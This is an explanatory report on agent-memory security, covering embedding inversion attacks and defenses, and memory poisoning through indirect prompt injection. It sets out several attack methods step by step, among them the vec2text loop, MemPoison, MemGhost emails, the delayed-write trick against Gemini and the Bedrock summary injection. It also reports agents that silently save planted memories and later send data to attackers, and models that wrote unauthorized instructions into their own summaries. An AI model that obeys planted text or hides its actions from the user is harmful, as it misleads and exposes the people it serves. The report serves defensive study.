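Agents that store information selectively can leave out details that connect entries to a person but don't help with the task. This can't prevent every harmful combination, since almost any entry might become a clue. For example, an assistant could repeat the note "Send approvals to the deputy until June 30, then check who approves" to a supplier word for word without revealing anything about anyone's health.

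## What stored embeddings reveal

Many retrieval stores hold each entry both as text and as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Software can often reconstruct a short text from its embedding and can recover some information about a longer one, a process researchers call embedding inversion. Sharing embeddings with outside services can therefore expose the text, though developers have often treated it as safe because nobody can read a list of 768 numbers.

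### When inversion matters

Inversion adds little risk when a store keeps the text next to the embedding, as Mem0 does, because a thief who copies the store can read the text directly. The risk comes mainly from embeddings stored without their text. For example, a company might keep its documents on its own computers and send only the embeddings to a hosted search service, which returns the ID numbers of the best matches. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues asked whether such a service could reconstruct the documents from the embeddings.

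Embeddings can also leak without the text. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes an attacker who intercepts traffic between an agent and its database, and an insider who exposes the database by misconfiguring it. A company might keep only embeddings to hold less personal data, but *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) warns that the text may still be recoverable from them.

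Search systems turn questions into embeddings, as they do documents. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) points out that a system searching only public documents can still receive private questions, such as one about the user's illness. A log of those questions' embeddings would need protection even though the documents do not.

### How vec2text reconstructs a text

An embedding has ample room for a short text. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so that it takes 15 bits to specify each one. A text of 32 tokens, about one long sentence, then takes 32 × 15 = 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has 12,288 bits. An embedding model doesn't try to preserve exact words, since its purpose is to place similar texts close together. But two different texts rarely get the same embedding, so in principle an attacker can find the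 original by looking for the text whose embedding fits best:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ is the embedding model, and x ranges over all possible texts. If the embedding of a guess has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with e, the attacker can be almost certain that the guess is right. However, this example has 2^480 possible texts of 32 tokens, far too many to try.

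Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, makes a guess and improves it:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that produced the stolen embedding.
3. The software subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one.
4. A second language model, the corrector, uses the difference to write a better guess.
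5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guesses stop improving or it reaches a set number of rounds.

The formula for the corrected guess is

p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e) = Σ p(x⁽ᵗ⁾ | e) · p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, ê⁽ᵗ⁾), with ê⁽ᵗ⁾ = φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾)

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the guess after t rounds and ê⁽ᵗ⁾ is its embedding. The second factor is the corrector. It gives the probability of each new text, given the stolen embedding, the current guess and the current guess's embedding. The sum covers every possible current guess, which would take too long to compute, so the software follows only the most promising ones.

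In one example of reconstructing text from its embedding, the original sentence gave an artist's date and place of birth. The first guess had the right name but the wrong day, year and town. The second had the right year and a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, but the day and town were still wrong. The fourth guess matched the original exactly. An attacker may therefore learn what a text is about well before recovering its exact details.

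Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from the embeddings of GTR, an open model, when it ran for 50 rounds and kept several candidates in each. With a single candidate, it recovered 41%, and none of its first guesses was exactly right. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it exactly recovered at best 61% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8% of texts that averaged 81 tokens.

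The attack was inexpensive. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding 5 million training texts of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at 2023 prices. Their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors.

### Attacks that need less

An attacker using vec2text must know which embedding model produced the stolen embeddings, be able to query that model, and train new models for it. Later methods each remove some of these requirements.

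*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) showed that an attacker with some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings doesn't need to query the embedding model. The attacker uses the pairs to train an imitation of it. Chen and colleagues put the number of pairs at about 8,000, and their own method, ALGEN, works with 1,000 or fewer. The attacker first trains a model on public text to turn the embeddings of their own embedding model back into words. They then look for a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into their own:

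E_V W ≈ E_A

E_V contains the victim's embeddings of the leaked texts, and E_A contains the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. The best-fitting matrix has a standard solution, W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹E_VᵀE_A, so this step requires no training.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN had a ROUGE-L score of about 41 on two OpenAI models. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the original wording a reconstruction keeps in the right order. Random embeddings scored 7, and vec2text scored below 20 on four open models with at most 1,000 pairs. With a single pair, ALGEN scored about 10, which is not much better than random.

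An attacker who can query the embedding model may not need any leaked pairs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, which works on any embedding model without new training. It uses an ordinary language model to write a text word by word, starting from the prompt "tell me a story", and keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A correction model, trained once and reusable for every embedding model, can bring the wording closer to the original.

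The researchers tested ZSinvert on the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, the defunct energy company. Each email took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. They then asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction revealed any information about the original email, and it answered yes for between 82% and 92% of them, depending on the embedding model. This is a lenient test. One ungrammatical reconstruction revealed that the recipient had been promoted to managing director, but a reconstruction that revealed only the general topic would have counted equally.

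The attacker may not need to know which model produced the embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found that different models arrange texts similarly enough for software to translate between their embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, learns from one collection of embeddings from the unknown model and another from a model the attacker has, and the two can come from entirely different texts. Training rewards translations that resemble real embeddings from the attacker's model, that return to the original when translated back, and that keep similar embeddings similar.

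Jha and colleagues turned the translated embeddings into text using Zhang and colleagues' approach. For the best pair of models, this text revealed information from 80% of the 50 emails sampled. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses simpler, linear transformations to align embeddings.

The original vec2vec needs a large collection of stolen embeddings. In one test, when it was trained on a million embeddings, 92% of its translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. That rate fell to 81% with 50,000 training embeddings and to 1% with 10,000. One person's memory store would probably be too small for this attack, but a hosted database with many customers' entries could be large enough.

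The table summarizes what each attack needs besides the stolen embeddings.

| Method | Access to the embedding model | Leaked pairs of texts and embeddings | New training for each embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | None, since the attacker can make millions of pairs by querying the model | Yes, two language models |
| Transferable attack | No | About 8,000 | Yes, an imitation model |
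| ALGEN | No | Up to 1,000 | No, only one matrix |
| ZSinvert | Yes | None | No |
| vec2vec | No | None, but at least tens of thousands of stolen embeddings | Yes, a translator |

Hiding the name of the embedding model is also weak protection. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system by sending it unusual queries, such as strings of random letters, and comparing the documents it returned with those each candidate model would return. Their attack requires a list of candidates and a public document collection, so it wouldn't work directly on a private memory store. But if a company used the same embedding model for a public help page and a private store, an attacker could identify the model through the help page.

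### Results for commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes tested whether vec2text still works on newer commercial models. They trained it separately for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and the older GTR, using about 8.8 million web passages. They then tried it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

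| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records. They may have been easier to recover because many health questions begin the same way. The researchers didn't check how well a language model could guess the texts without the embeddings, so some of the success could come from predictable wording. They also trained each attack only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

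A more determined attacker could probably recover more, because the test allowed only five rounds of correction and tracked one candidate at a time. In 2023, tracking several candidates over 50 rounds raised exact recovery for OpenAI's older model from 15% to 61%. The newer test's rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but given these limits, they don't show that commercial models have become safer.

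The exact recovery rate also understates what an attacker learns. In one of Elaasar and Lopes' examples, the attack reconstructed a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes as one about its symptoms and treatment, which counts as a failure even though it reveals the disease.

### Long passages, names and keys

Many memory entries are about as short as the texts in these tests. "The user prefers morning meetings", for example, has 33 characters. A system that extracts one-line facts from conversations therefore produces the kind of text that is easiest to reconstruct.

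Longer passages are much harder to recover word for word, but their embeddings still reveal a lot. Vec2text exactly recovered only 8% of the texts in a set averaging 81 tokens, but its reconstructions scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. For texts from other sources that were close to 128 tokens long, the scores were roughly 50 to 65. Morris and colleagues did not test longer passages, although many systems embed them. An embedding of several pages would presumably reveal the topic more readily than a particular sentence.

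The evidence on names is mixed. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text, which was trained on Wikipedia, on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes containing invented patient names, and it recovered 89% of full names. ALGEN did much worse on names and numbers. With OpenAI's older model, it scored 34 out of 100 for organizations and about 14 for dates. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure names separately. A partly wrong name can still identify someone. In one hospital note, vec2text changed "Arntson" to "Arpson", which a colleague would easily recognize.

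An attacker who can guess the form of an entry may not need to invert its embedding. With a staff list and the right embedding model, they could embed "[name] is on medical leave" for every employee and see which sentence comes closest to the stolen embedding. Jha and colleagues tried something similar on medical records, comparing the records' translated embeddings with embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 90% of the records, depending on the pair of models.

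API keys are probably the hardest to recover from an embedding. A language model can fill gaps in a sentence because some words are likelier than others, but a random key has no such pattern, and one wrong character makes the recovered key useless. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that vec2text could recover some passwords from a 2015 leak. Its typical example, "lamborghin1", is a misspelled word and a digit, so this result is weak evidence about random keys. None of the studies described here tested API keys. The likely difficulty of recovering a key is not a good reason to embed one, especially as the entry's text is usually stored beside the embedding.

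### Adding noise

The simplest defense is to add a small random number to each part of the embedding:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here ε is random noise and λ sets its strength. Morris and colleagues measured search quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. With λ = 0.01, the average score fell only from 0.302 to 0.296, while Vec2text's score for matching the original wording fell from 80 to 10 out of 100. With λ = 0.1, search stopped working almost completely.

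Adding noise at a level of 0.01 protects embeddings against only some attacks. When Zhang and colleagues added this much noise, ZSinvert reconstructed text about as well as before. The noise also had little effect on ALGEN. It lowered ALGEN's ROUGE-L score on OpenAI's older model from 38 to 36, while the accuracy of a program that used the embeddings to classify sentences fell from 74.5% to 67%.

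Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits also made vec2text less effective while preserving search quality. However, they tested rounding only against vec2text, and ZSinvert may well tolerate small rounding errors as it tolerates noise. Rounding also saves space, so it may be worth doing anyway.

Eguard, another proposed defense, trains a network to alter embeddings so they stay useful but reveal less of the text. Like adding noise, it needs testing against attacks it was not designed to stop.

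Differential privacy adds noise to embeddings to set a mathematical limit on how much they can reveal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reduced ALGEN's reconstructions to about the level of random embeddings. With the weakest privacy setting, the embeddings remained almost as useful for classifying sentences. These results look better than the researchers' conclusion that none of the defenses they tried was adequate. However, they did not test search, which depends on small differences between embeddings. Their classifiers could also learn from far more examples than the attack's 1,000 pairs, so an attacker with more pairs might do better.

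### Secret transformations and encryption

A company could also change its embeddings in a way that only it knows. The simplest version multiplies every embedding by a secret number c. Search works exactly as before, because cosine similarity depends on an embedding's direction and not its length. But this is also why the defense fails. As Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out, an attacker can cancel the secret number by scaling each embedding to length 1:

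(c × e) / |c × e| = e / |e|

Secretly shuffling the positions of the numbers in each embedding gives stronger protection. If the company shuffles queries and entries in the same way, search results don't change, but an attacker can no longer compare a guess's embedding directly with a stolen one. That should stop vec2text and ZSinvert in their usual form. ALGEN can still get around the shuffle with leaked pairs, because it can learn the shuffle as a matrix. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the embeddings, ALGEN's score on OpenAI's older model fell only from 38 to 34. A more complex secret transformation lowered the score to 32, but also cut the accuracy of sentence classification from 74.5% to 64.5%. Secret transformations may help as long as no pairs leak, but an attacker who can add entries to the store and read the resulting embeddings can make new pairs.

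Ordinary encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk or backup without affecting search results. But most search software has to decrypt embeddings to compare them, so a hosted service with the decryption key can read them, as can someone who breaks into the running system. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare embeddings without decrypting them, which gives much stronger protection against the host but requires far more computation.

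### Storing questions instead of documents

In Feng and colleagues' method, a language model writes ten questions or search phrases that a document could answer. The system embeds these "shadow queries" instead of the document and stores them in random order, with a list that links each one to its document. When a user's question resembles a shadow query, the system retrieves the linked document. An attacker who inverts one of the embeddings gets a shadow query instead of the document's text.

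The researchers tested this on ten datasets, with documents cut to 32 tokens, and compared it with noise at a level of 0.01. The table gives averages over the datasets. Word overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words vec2text's reconstruction shares with the original.

| Defense | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 0.91 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.40 |
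| Shadow queries | 0.415 | 0.27 |
| Shadow queries, when the attacker knows about them | 0.415 | 0.34 |

In the last row, the attacker looks for embeddings that seem to belong to the same document, reconstructs the questions and has a language model combine them. This works somewhat better than inverting a single embedding, but still doesn't recover much of the original wording.

The loss in search quality is small on average but varies by dataset. On one dataset of arguments and counterarguments, NDCG@10 fell from 0.412 to 0.337. On full-length scientific abstracts, shadow queries improved search, perhaps because the language model had more text to work from. The method also requires ten embeddings for each document, a language model to write the questions, and a safe place for the list that links them to documents.

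Shadow queries may not suit memory entries well. For the note "Send approvals to the deputy while the colleague is on medical leave," a natural question would be "Who approves invoices during the colleague's medical leave?" An attacker who recovered that question would learn about the leave, even if the question shared few words with the note. Word overlap doesn't measure this kind of leak. Feng and colleagues tested only vec2text, so it isn't clear how much ZSinvert would recover.

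### How to classify and protect embeddings

A company should give an embedding the same classification as the text it came from. If a note about a colleague's medical leave counts as health data, so should its embedding. This may be too cautious for an embedding of a long document, but no one can easily tell in advance which details an attacker could recover, and attacks have become easier since 2023. Noise or shadow queries can add protection, but they don't justify a lower classification.

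The assistant should remove the accounting key and the reason for the colleague's absence before creating an embedding. If an outside company runs the embedding model, as with text-embedding-3-small, that company receives the text itself, so changing the embedding afterward can't keep those details from it.

The search service should never return raw embeddings, and the access limits on an entry's text should also cover its embedding, including any copies in logs, caches and backups. A company that wouldn't trust a hosting service with its documents shouldn't send it embeddings of those documents, unless the service can search them in encrypted form. When someone deletes an entry, the system must also delete its embedding, which can remain after the text is gone.

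If embeddings leak, the company should respond as if the original text had leaked. It would need to identify the people the text concerned and replace any credentials in it. To do that, it needs a record of which text each embedding came from, stored where the thief could not also copy it.

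## How attackers plant content in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning is an attack that causes an agent to save false or malicious content that affects its later behavior. It often begins with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An ordinary injection works only while that text is in the model's context window, but memory poisoning needs just one successful write because the agent loads the saved content back into its context in later sessions.

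The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. If a criminal rather than the supplier wrote the line about the new bank account, the assistant could still save it as an ordinary business fact.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

For the criminal to get paid, three things have to happen:

1. The assistant reads the email and saves the new account number. It may shorten or reword the line, as long as the number survives.
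2. Next month, the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, and the memory search returns the entry.
3. The assistant uses the number from memory instead of the one on the real invoice, and doesn't check with the user.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given". With invented probabilities of 80%, 90% and 50%, the result is 36%, which is lower than any of the three. A high rate at one stage therefore says little about the attack as a whole.

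However, the write has to succeed only once, while the other two stages are repeated with every invoice. If, after a successful write, each of three monthly payments had an independent 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) of going to the criminal, the overall chance that at least one did would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.55³), or about 67%. The real supplier would probably complain about a missing payment before long, but there might never be a similar check on a false memory about which software company to trust.

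### From database access to a single document

Early attacks assumed that the attacker had more access than most outsiders do. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. MINJA, from 2025, only required the attacker to query the agent like any other user, and the agent saved the malicious records itself. But *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MINJA still requires those records to enter a memory that the victim also uses. Giving each user a separate store, which defeats the MEXTRA attack, therefore also blocks MINJA.

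*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. MINJA needs a different text for each question the attacker wants to influence. Both attacks are also designed for memory that stores text unchanged, but systems such as Mem0 first extract facts and reword them, which can remove the part the attack depends on. The MemPoison attack is designed to survive this step. It puts the false content in one connected statement with a trigger phrase that later retrieves the entry, so that the system is less likely to separate them. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because language models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite a text. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases.

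Later attacks need only a document that the agent reads while working. Giving each user a separate store doesn't stop them, because the agent is writing to the right user's memory on that user's behalf. But the attacker can't see the result and has to prepare a text that gets through all three stages without further help.

Attackers often add wording that resembles a user's likely questions so that searches will find the planted text, but this can make the text less likely to be stored in the first place. Zang and colleagues tested four of these attacks on four memory systems, using 100 cases, and found that the added wording reduced the average share of attacks that got text into memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also removed some of the added wording. Searches found 93.1% of the planted texts when the researchers put them directly into the store, but 77.9% after the systems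 had processed them. The researchers' own attack tests each draft on a local copy of the whole process and revises it to fix whichever stage is failing. Its rate of complete success was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack.

### How often models save planted memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured each stage separately on six recent models in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They built 700 test cases, each pairing a realistic document, such as a news article, patent or piece of code, with a false claim about the user that an attacker wants the assistant to remember. In 500 cases, the claim is about a preference, belief or personal trait, such as a favorite brand. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does, such as where it uploads exported files.

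The researchers used one language model to write the attack and another to review its failures and suggest improvements. This produced a template that works with any document and any false memory, so an attacker wouldn't have to write a new one for each victim. A third model judged whether the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did.

| Model | Preferences and traits, assistant writes | Actions, assistant writes | Preferences and traits, separate writer | Actions, separate writer |
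|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 5.5 |

In the first two columns of figures, the assistant has its own memory tool. In the last two, a separate model reads the user's question and the assistant's reply, then decides what to save. That model never sees the document, so the attack has to get the assistant to repeat the false memory in its reply. This extra step lowered the rate for every model. The rate also depended heavily on which model decided what to save. In a smaller test on 70 documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24% of the planted memories and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 64%.

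The template worked much better than a simpler attack that put the false claim in a made-up user review. With their own memory tools, the two GPT models saved less than 5% of the claims in these reviews and Sonnet saved none, but DeepSeek saved 79% of the claims about preferences and traits.

In 42% of the preference cases where Sonnet saved nothing, it explicitly refused, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. Most other models just ignored the instruction, so the user would not know about the attempted attack.

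These rates depend on both the model and the product around it. The researchers imitated each company's product, including how it presents uploaded documents to the model. When they gave GPT-5.5 a setup in the style of Claude or Gemini, it saved fewer planted memories. Sonnet still resisted the action cases under more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also matters.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' websites. Sonnet 4.6 saved 24 of 25 planted memories, as did ChatGPT. The researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so this result is consistent with Sonnet's lower rates in the table. Attacks developed on an imitation can therefore work on the real product.

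### From a saved memory to a harmful action

The next table shows the percentage of cases that passed each of the three stages, and the product of those rates. Each later rate is calculated only from cases that passed the earlier stages. All the requests were related to the planted memory, such as a request to pay a supplier when the memory concerns that supplier's bank account. A separate model selected which memories to retrieve. The write rates differ somewhat from those above because this table covers one fixed version of the attack, with 100 cases in each row.

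| Model and type of memory | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, preferences and traits | 100.0 | 95.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.5, actions | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferences and traits | 92.0 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, actions | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferences and traits | 72.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 52.0 |
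| Claude Sonnet 4.6, actions | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.5 saved every planted preference, but the whole attack succeeded in only 58% of those cases, mostly because the model often didn't use what it retrieved. Sonnet's protection against harmful actions came almost entirely from the first stage, where it saved only three of the memories meant to cause them. It then acted on all three. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but in a larger test that began with false memories already in the store, Sonnet acted on 60% of the related ones it received, and the other models acted on 79% to 89%. The 60% to 89% range highlighted in the paper's summary therefore describes only the last stage of the attack.

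Models seem to be more careful when saving a memory than when acting on one already saved. Memories that would make an agent leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but once they were stored, the models acted on them in 44% to 67% of cases, more often than on any other type. An instruction to send files to an unfamiliar address looks suspicious in a stranger's document but may look like an established routine in the agent's own memory.

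When the user's request had nothing to do with the planted memory, success rates for the whole attack were between 0% and 5%, mainly because the model that selected memories usually left the false one out. An ordinary embedding search gave much less protection against planted memories about actions. With 40 to 60 entries in the store, it placed the planted memory in the top five for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. Instructions about how to carry out tasks resemble almost any request to carry out a task, and this search had no minimum score.

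This pattern suits the criminal in the supplier example. An entry about the supplier's bank account has no effect on most days, so the user sees nothing odd, and the assistant retrieves it when she asks for a payment to be made.

### One email and no second chance

Sonnet's low write rates depend partly on the attack. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write emails that plant memories in personal agents. During training, they tested its drafts on their own imitation agent and rewarded those that made the agent save a false memory without mentioning it to the user. The finished attack, MemGhost, sends the victim a single email and gets no feedback.

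In 56 test cases, the researchers sent these emails through a real mail server, mixed in with harmless ones. They checked whether the agent saved the false memory, whether its reply revealed the attack, and whether the memory changed its behavior in a new session. MemGhost succeeded from start to finish in 87.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, and in 71.4% with Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

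The second figure is well above the 52% and 3% that Pulipaka and colleagues found for the same model. The two studies used different software, false memories and attacks, so we can't tell which of these made Sonnet more vulnerable. But developers shouldn't assume that a model that did well against one attack will do well under other conditions.

A user is unlikely to notice an attack like this. Personal agents usually hide their tool calls, and few people regularly read their agent's memory files. Many agents also check the inbox on a schedule and message the user only if something seems urgent. The invoice assistant could read the criminal's email at 3 a.m., save the account number and send the user no message.

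### Two agents with the same model

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues ran MPBench, their June 2026 benchmark of 3,240 attacks, on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings. On average, planted content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes.

The benchmark's six classes of attack together use all four write channels. In the table, "saved" is the percentage of attacks that reached memory. "Followed" is the percentage of saved entries that influenced the agent's answer to a related request in a later session.

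| What the attacker does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to save something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Tells it to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repeats a claim so that compaction treats it as important | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| States a plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
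| Invents a record of a past task that went well | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Adds a harmful step to work that the agent turns into a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |

Hermes has a looser rule than OpenClaw about what to save, so it stores many more claims that merely look useful. It also compacts its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, a threshold an attacker can reach with a moderately long text. Saved entries have more influence in Hermes because it loads its memory in every session, whereas OpenClaw searched for it.

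For plausible facts with no instruction attached, such as the false bank account, multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw (8.33% × 5.93%) and 27% on Hermes (64.5% × 42.12%). Hermes is more vulnerable because it saves more and always has its memory at hand, but these features are also meant to make it useful, since they make it less likely to forget what the user told it.

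Skills carry an additional risk because Hermes revises them as it uses them. If a planted step causes no error, the agent takes that as evidence that the procedure works. Later revisions can then build on the harmful step, which makes it harder to remove. For example, a procedure for paying invoices might come to include emailing a confirmation to the attacker's address and waiting for the reply.

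Results from a single model may not hold for others. The researchers also put the text planted in emails, Slack messages and web pages directly into the model's context and labeled it as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. Real agents often omit this label, so these attacks might succeed more often in practice.

### Why detectors miss plausible facts

Several companies and research groups have built detectors that check incoming text for prompt injection before an agent acts on it. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench. The first column of figures covers attacks with visible signs (commands, conditional commands and repetition). The second covers false facts, invented records and harmful steps in skills. The last gives the percentage of harmless texts wrongly flagged.

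| Detector | Attacks with visible signs caught | Attacks that look ordinary caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |

PromptArmor was the best by a wide margin, perhaps because it reads each text with a 70-billion-parameter language model. It still missed more than half of the attacks that look like ordinary content.

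Training on examples of memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. It raised PIGuard's detection rate for ordinary-looking attacks from 18% to 47%, but PIGuard became slightly worse at catching other attacks, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught fewer attacks overall than the original.

Prompt injection detectors scan for text containing commands to the agent, and a false claim contains no command. An honest supplier that changes banks could email exactly the same sentence as a criminal. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the email, such as a call to the phone number the company already has on file. A better detector could flag changes of bank details as risky, but it couldn't tell from the wording which ones are genuine.

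### Attempts seen in use

Companies already use memory poisoning as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products.

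Most of these companies used a button labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts also put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into memory. Website owners don't need any technical skill to do this, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to mention a site more often.

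This technique puts the prompt in the box where the user normally types, rather than hiding it in a document, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request. A rule that only the user may add to memory wouldn't help, because the user did click the button, though without knowing what it would do.

Microsoft counted attempts without measuring how many succeeded. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports of the problem in its own Copilot. The count covers only links in the email traffic Microsoft reviewed, so it doesn't show how common the practice is across the web.

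A planted recommendation is harder to notice than a stolen payment, because a user who asks for the best invoicing software and gets a confident answer has no missing money to alert her. The effect can also spread beyond the company that paid for it. If an assistant trusts a whole website, it may give extra weight to the comments there, which anyone can write.

### Demonstrations on real products

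Security researchers have poisoned the memory of several commercial products to show that it is possible. They attacked their own accounts or test systems, and their reports don't describe any real victims.

In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger describes how he planted false memories in Google's Gemini with a document about Albert Einstein. Gemini generally avoided using its memory tool while it processed an outside document, so Rehberger delayed the write. Hidden text in the document caused Gemini to end its summary with an instruction to save certain facts about the user if the user gave a common reply such as "yes" or "no". The summary then offered to tell the user more about Einstein. When Rehberger answered, Gemini treated the write as his own request and recorded that he was 102 years old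 and believed the earth was flat.

MPBench includes this method as the conditional command, which had the highest write rate of any attack on OpenClaw. Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, which partly fits the attack's requirements that the user open a malicious document and then continue the conversation. Gemini also displays a notice when it saves a memory. Embrace The Red argues that the effect on an individual user could still be serious.

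A different demonstration targeted compaction. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI agents. At the end of each session, Bedrock has a language model summarize the conversation, then loads the summary into the system prompt of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

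The attack started when the user gave the assistant a link to a malicious web page. Text hidden on the page imitated the markers that show where the conversation begins and ends to the model that summarizes it. The model therefore mistook part of the page for its own instructions and included the attacker's text in the summary. Nothing unusual appeared in the chat, because the hidden text affected only the summary. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server.

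Unit 42 ran this test with Guardrails, Bedrock's optional protection, switched off, and stresses that the problem is not a flaw in Amazon's platform. Amazon replied that switching on the protection against prompt attacks is effective. The test therefore shows what can happen to an agent with minimal protection. Developers who leave optional settings at their defaults may have such an agent without realizing it.

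Unauthorized instructions can end up in a summary even without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models had written such instructions into their own summaries.

Researchers at Cisco took over Claude Code's memory without persuading the model to save anything. They put the attack in a software package of the kind programmers routinely install. When the user asked Claude Code to set up a project, it offered to install the package, and the user approved. The package then ran a script that overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer. The script also changed the user's settings so that Claude Code would load its memory even if the user had turned that feature off.

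To test the effect, the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key. It recommended putting the key directly in a source code file that the whole team shares, advised against safer methods, and gave no warning. A poisoned memory can therefore expose credentials that were never stored in it.

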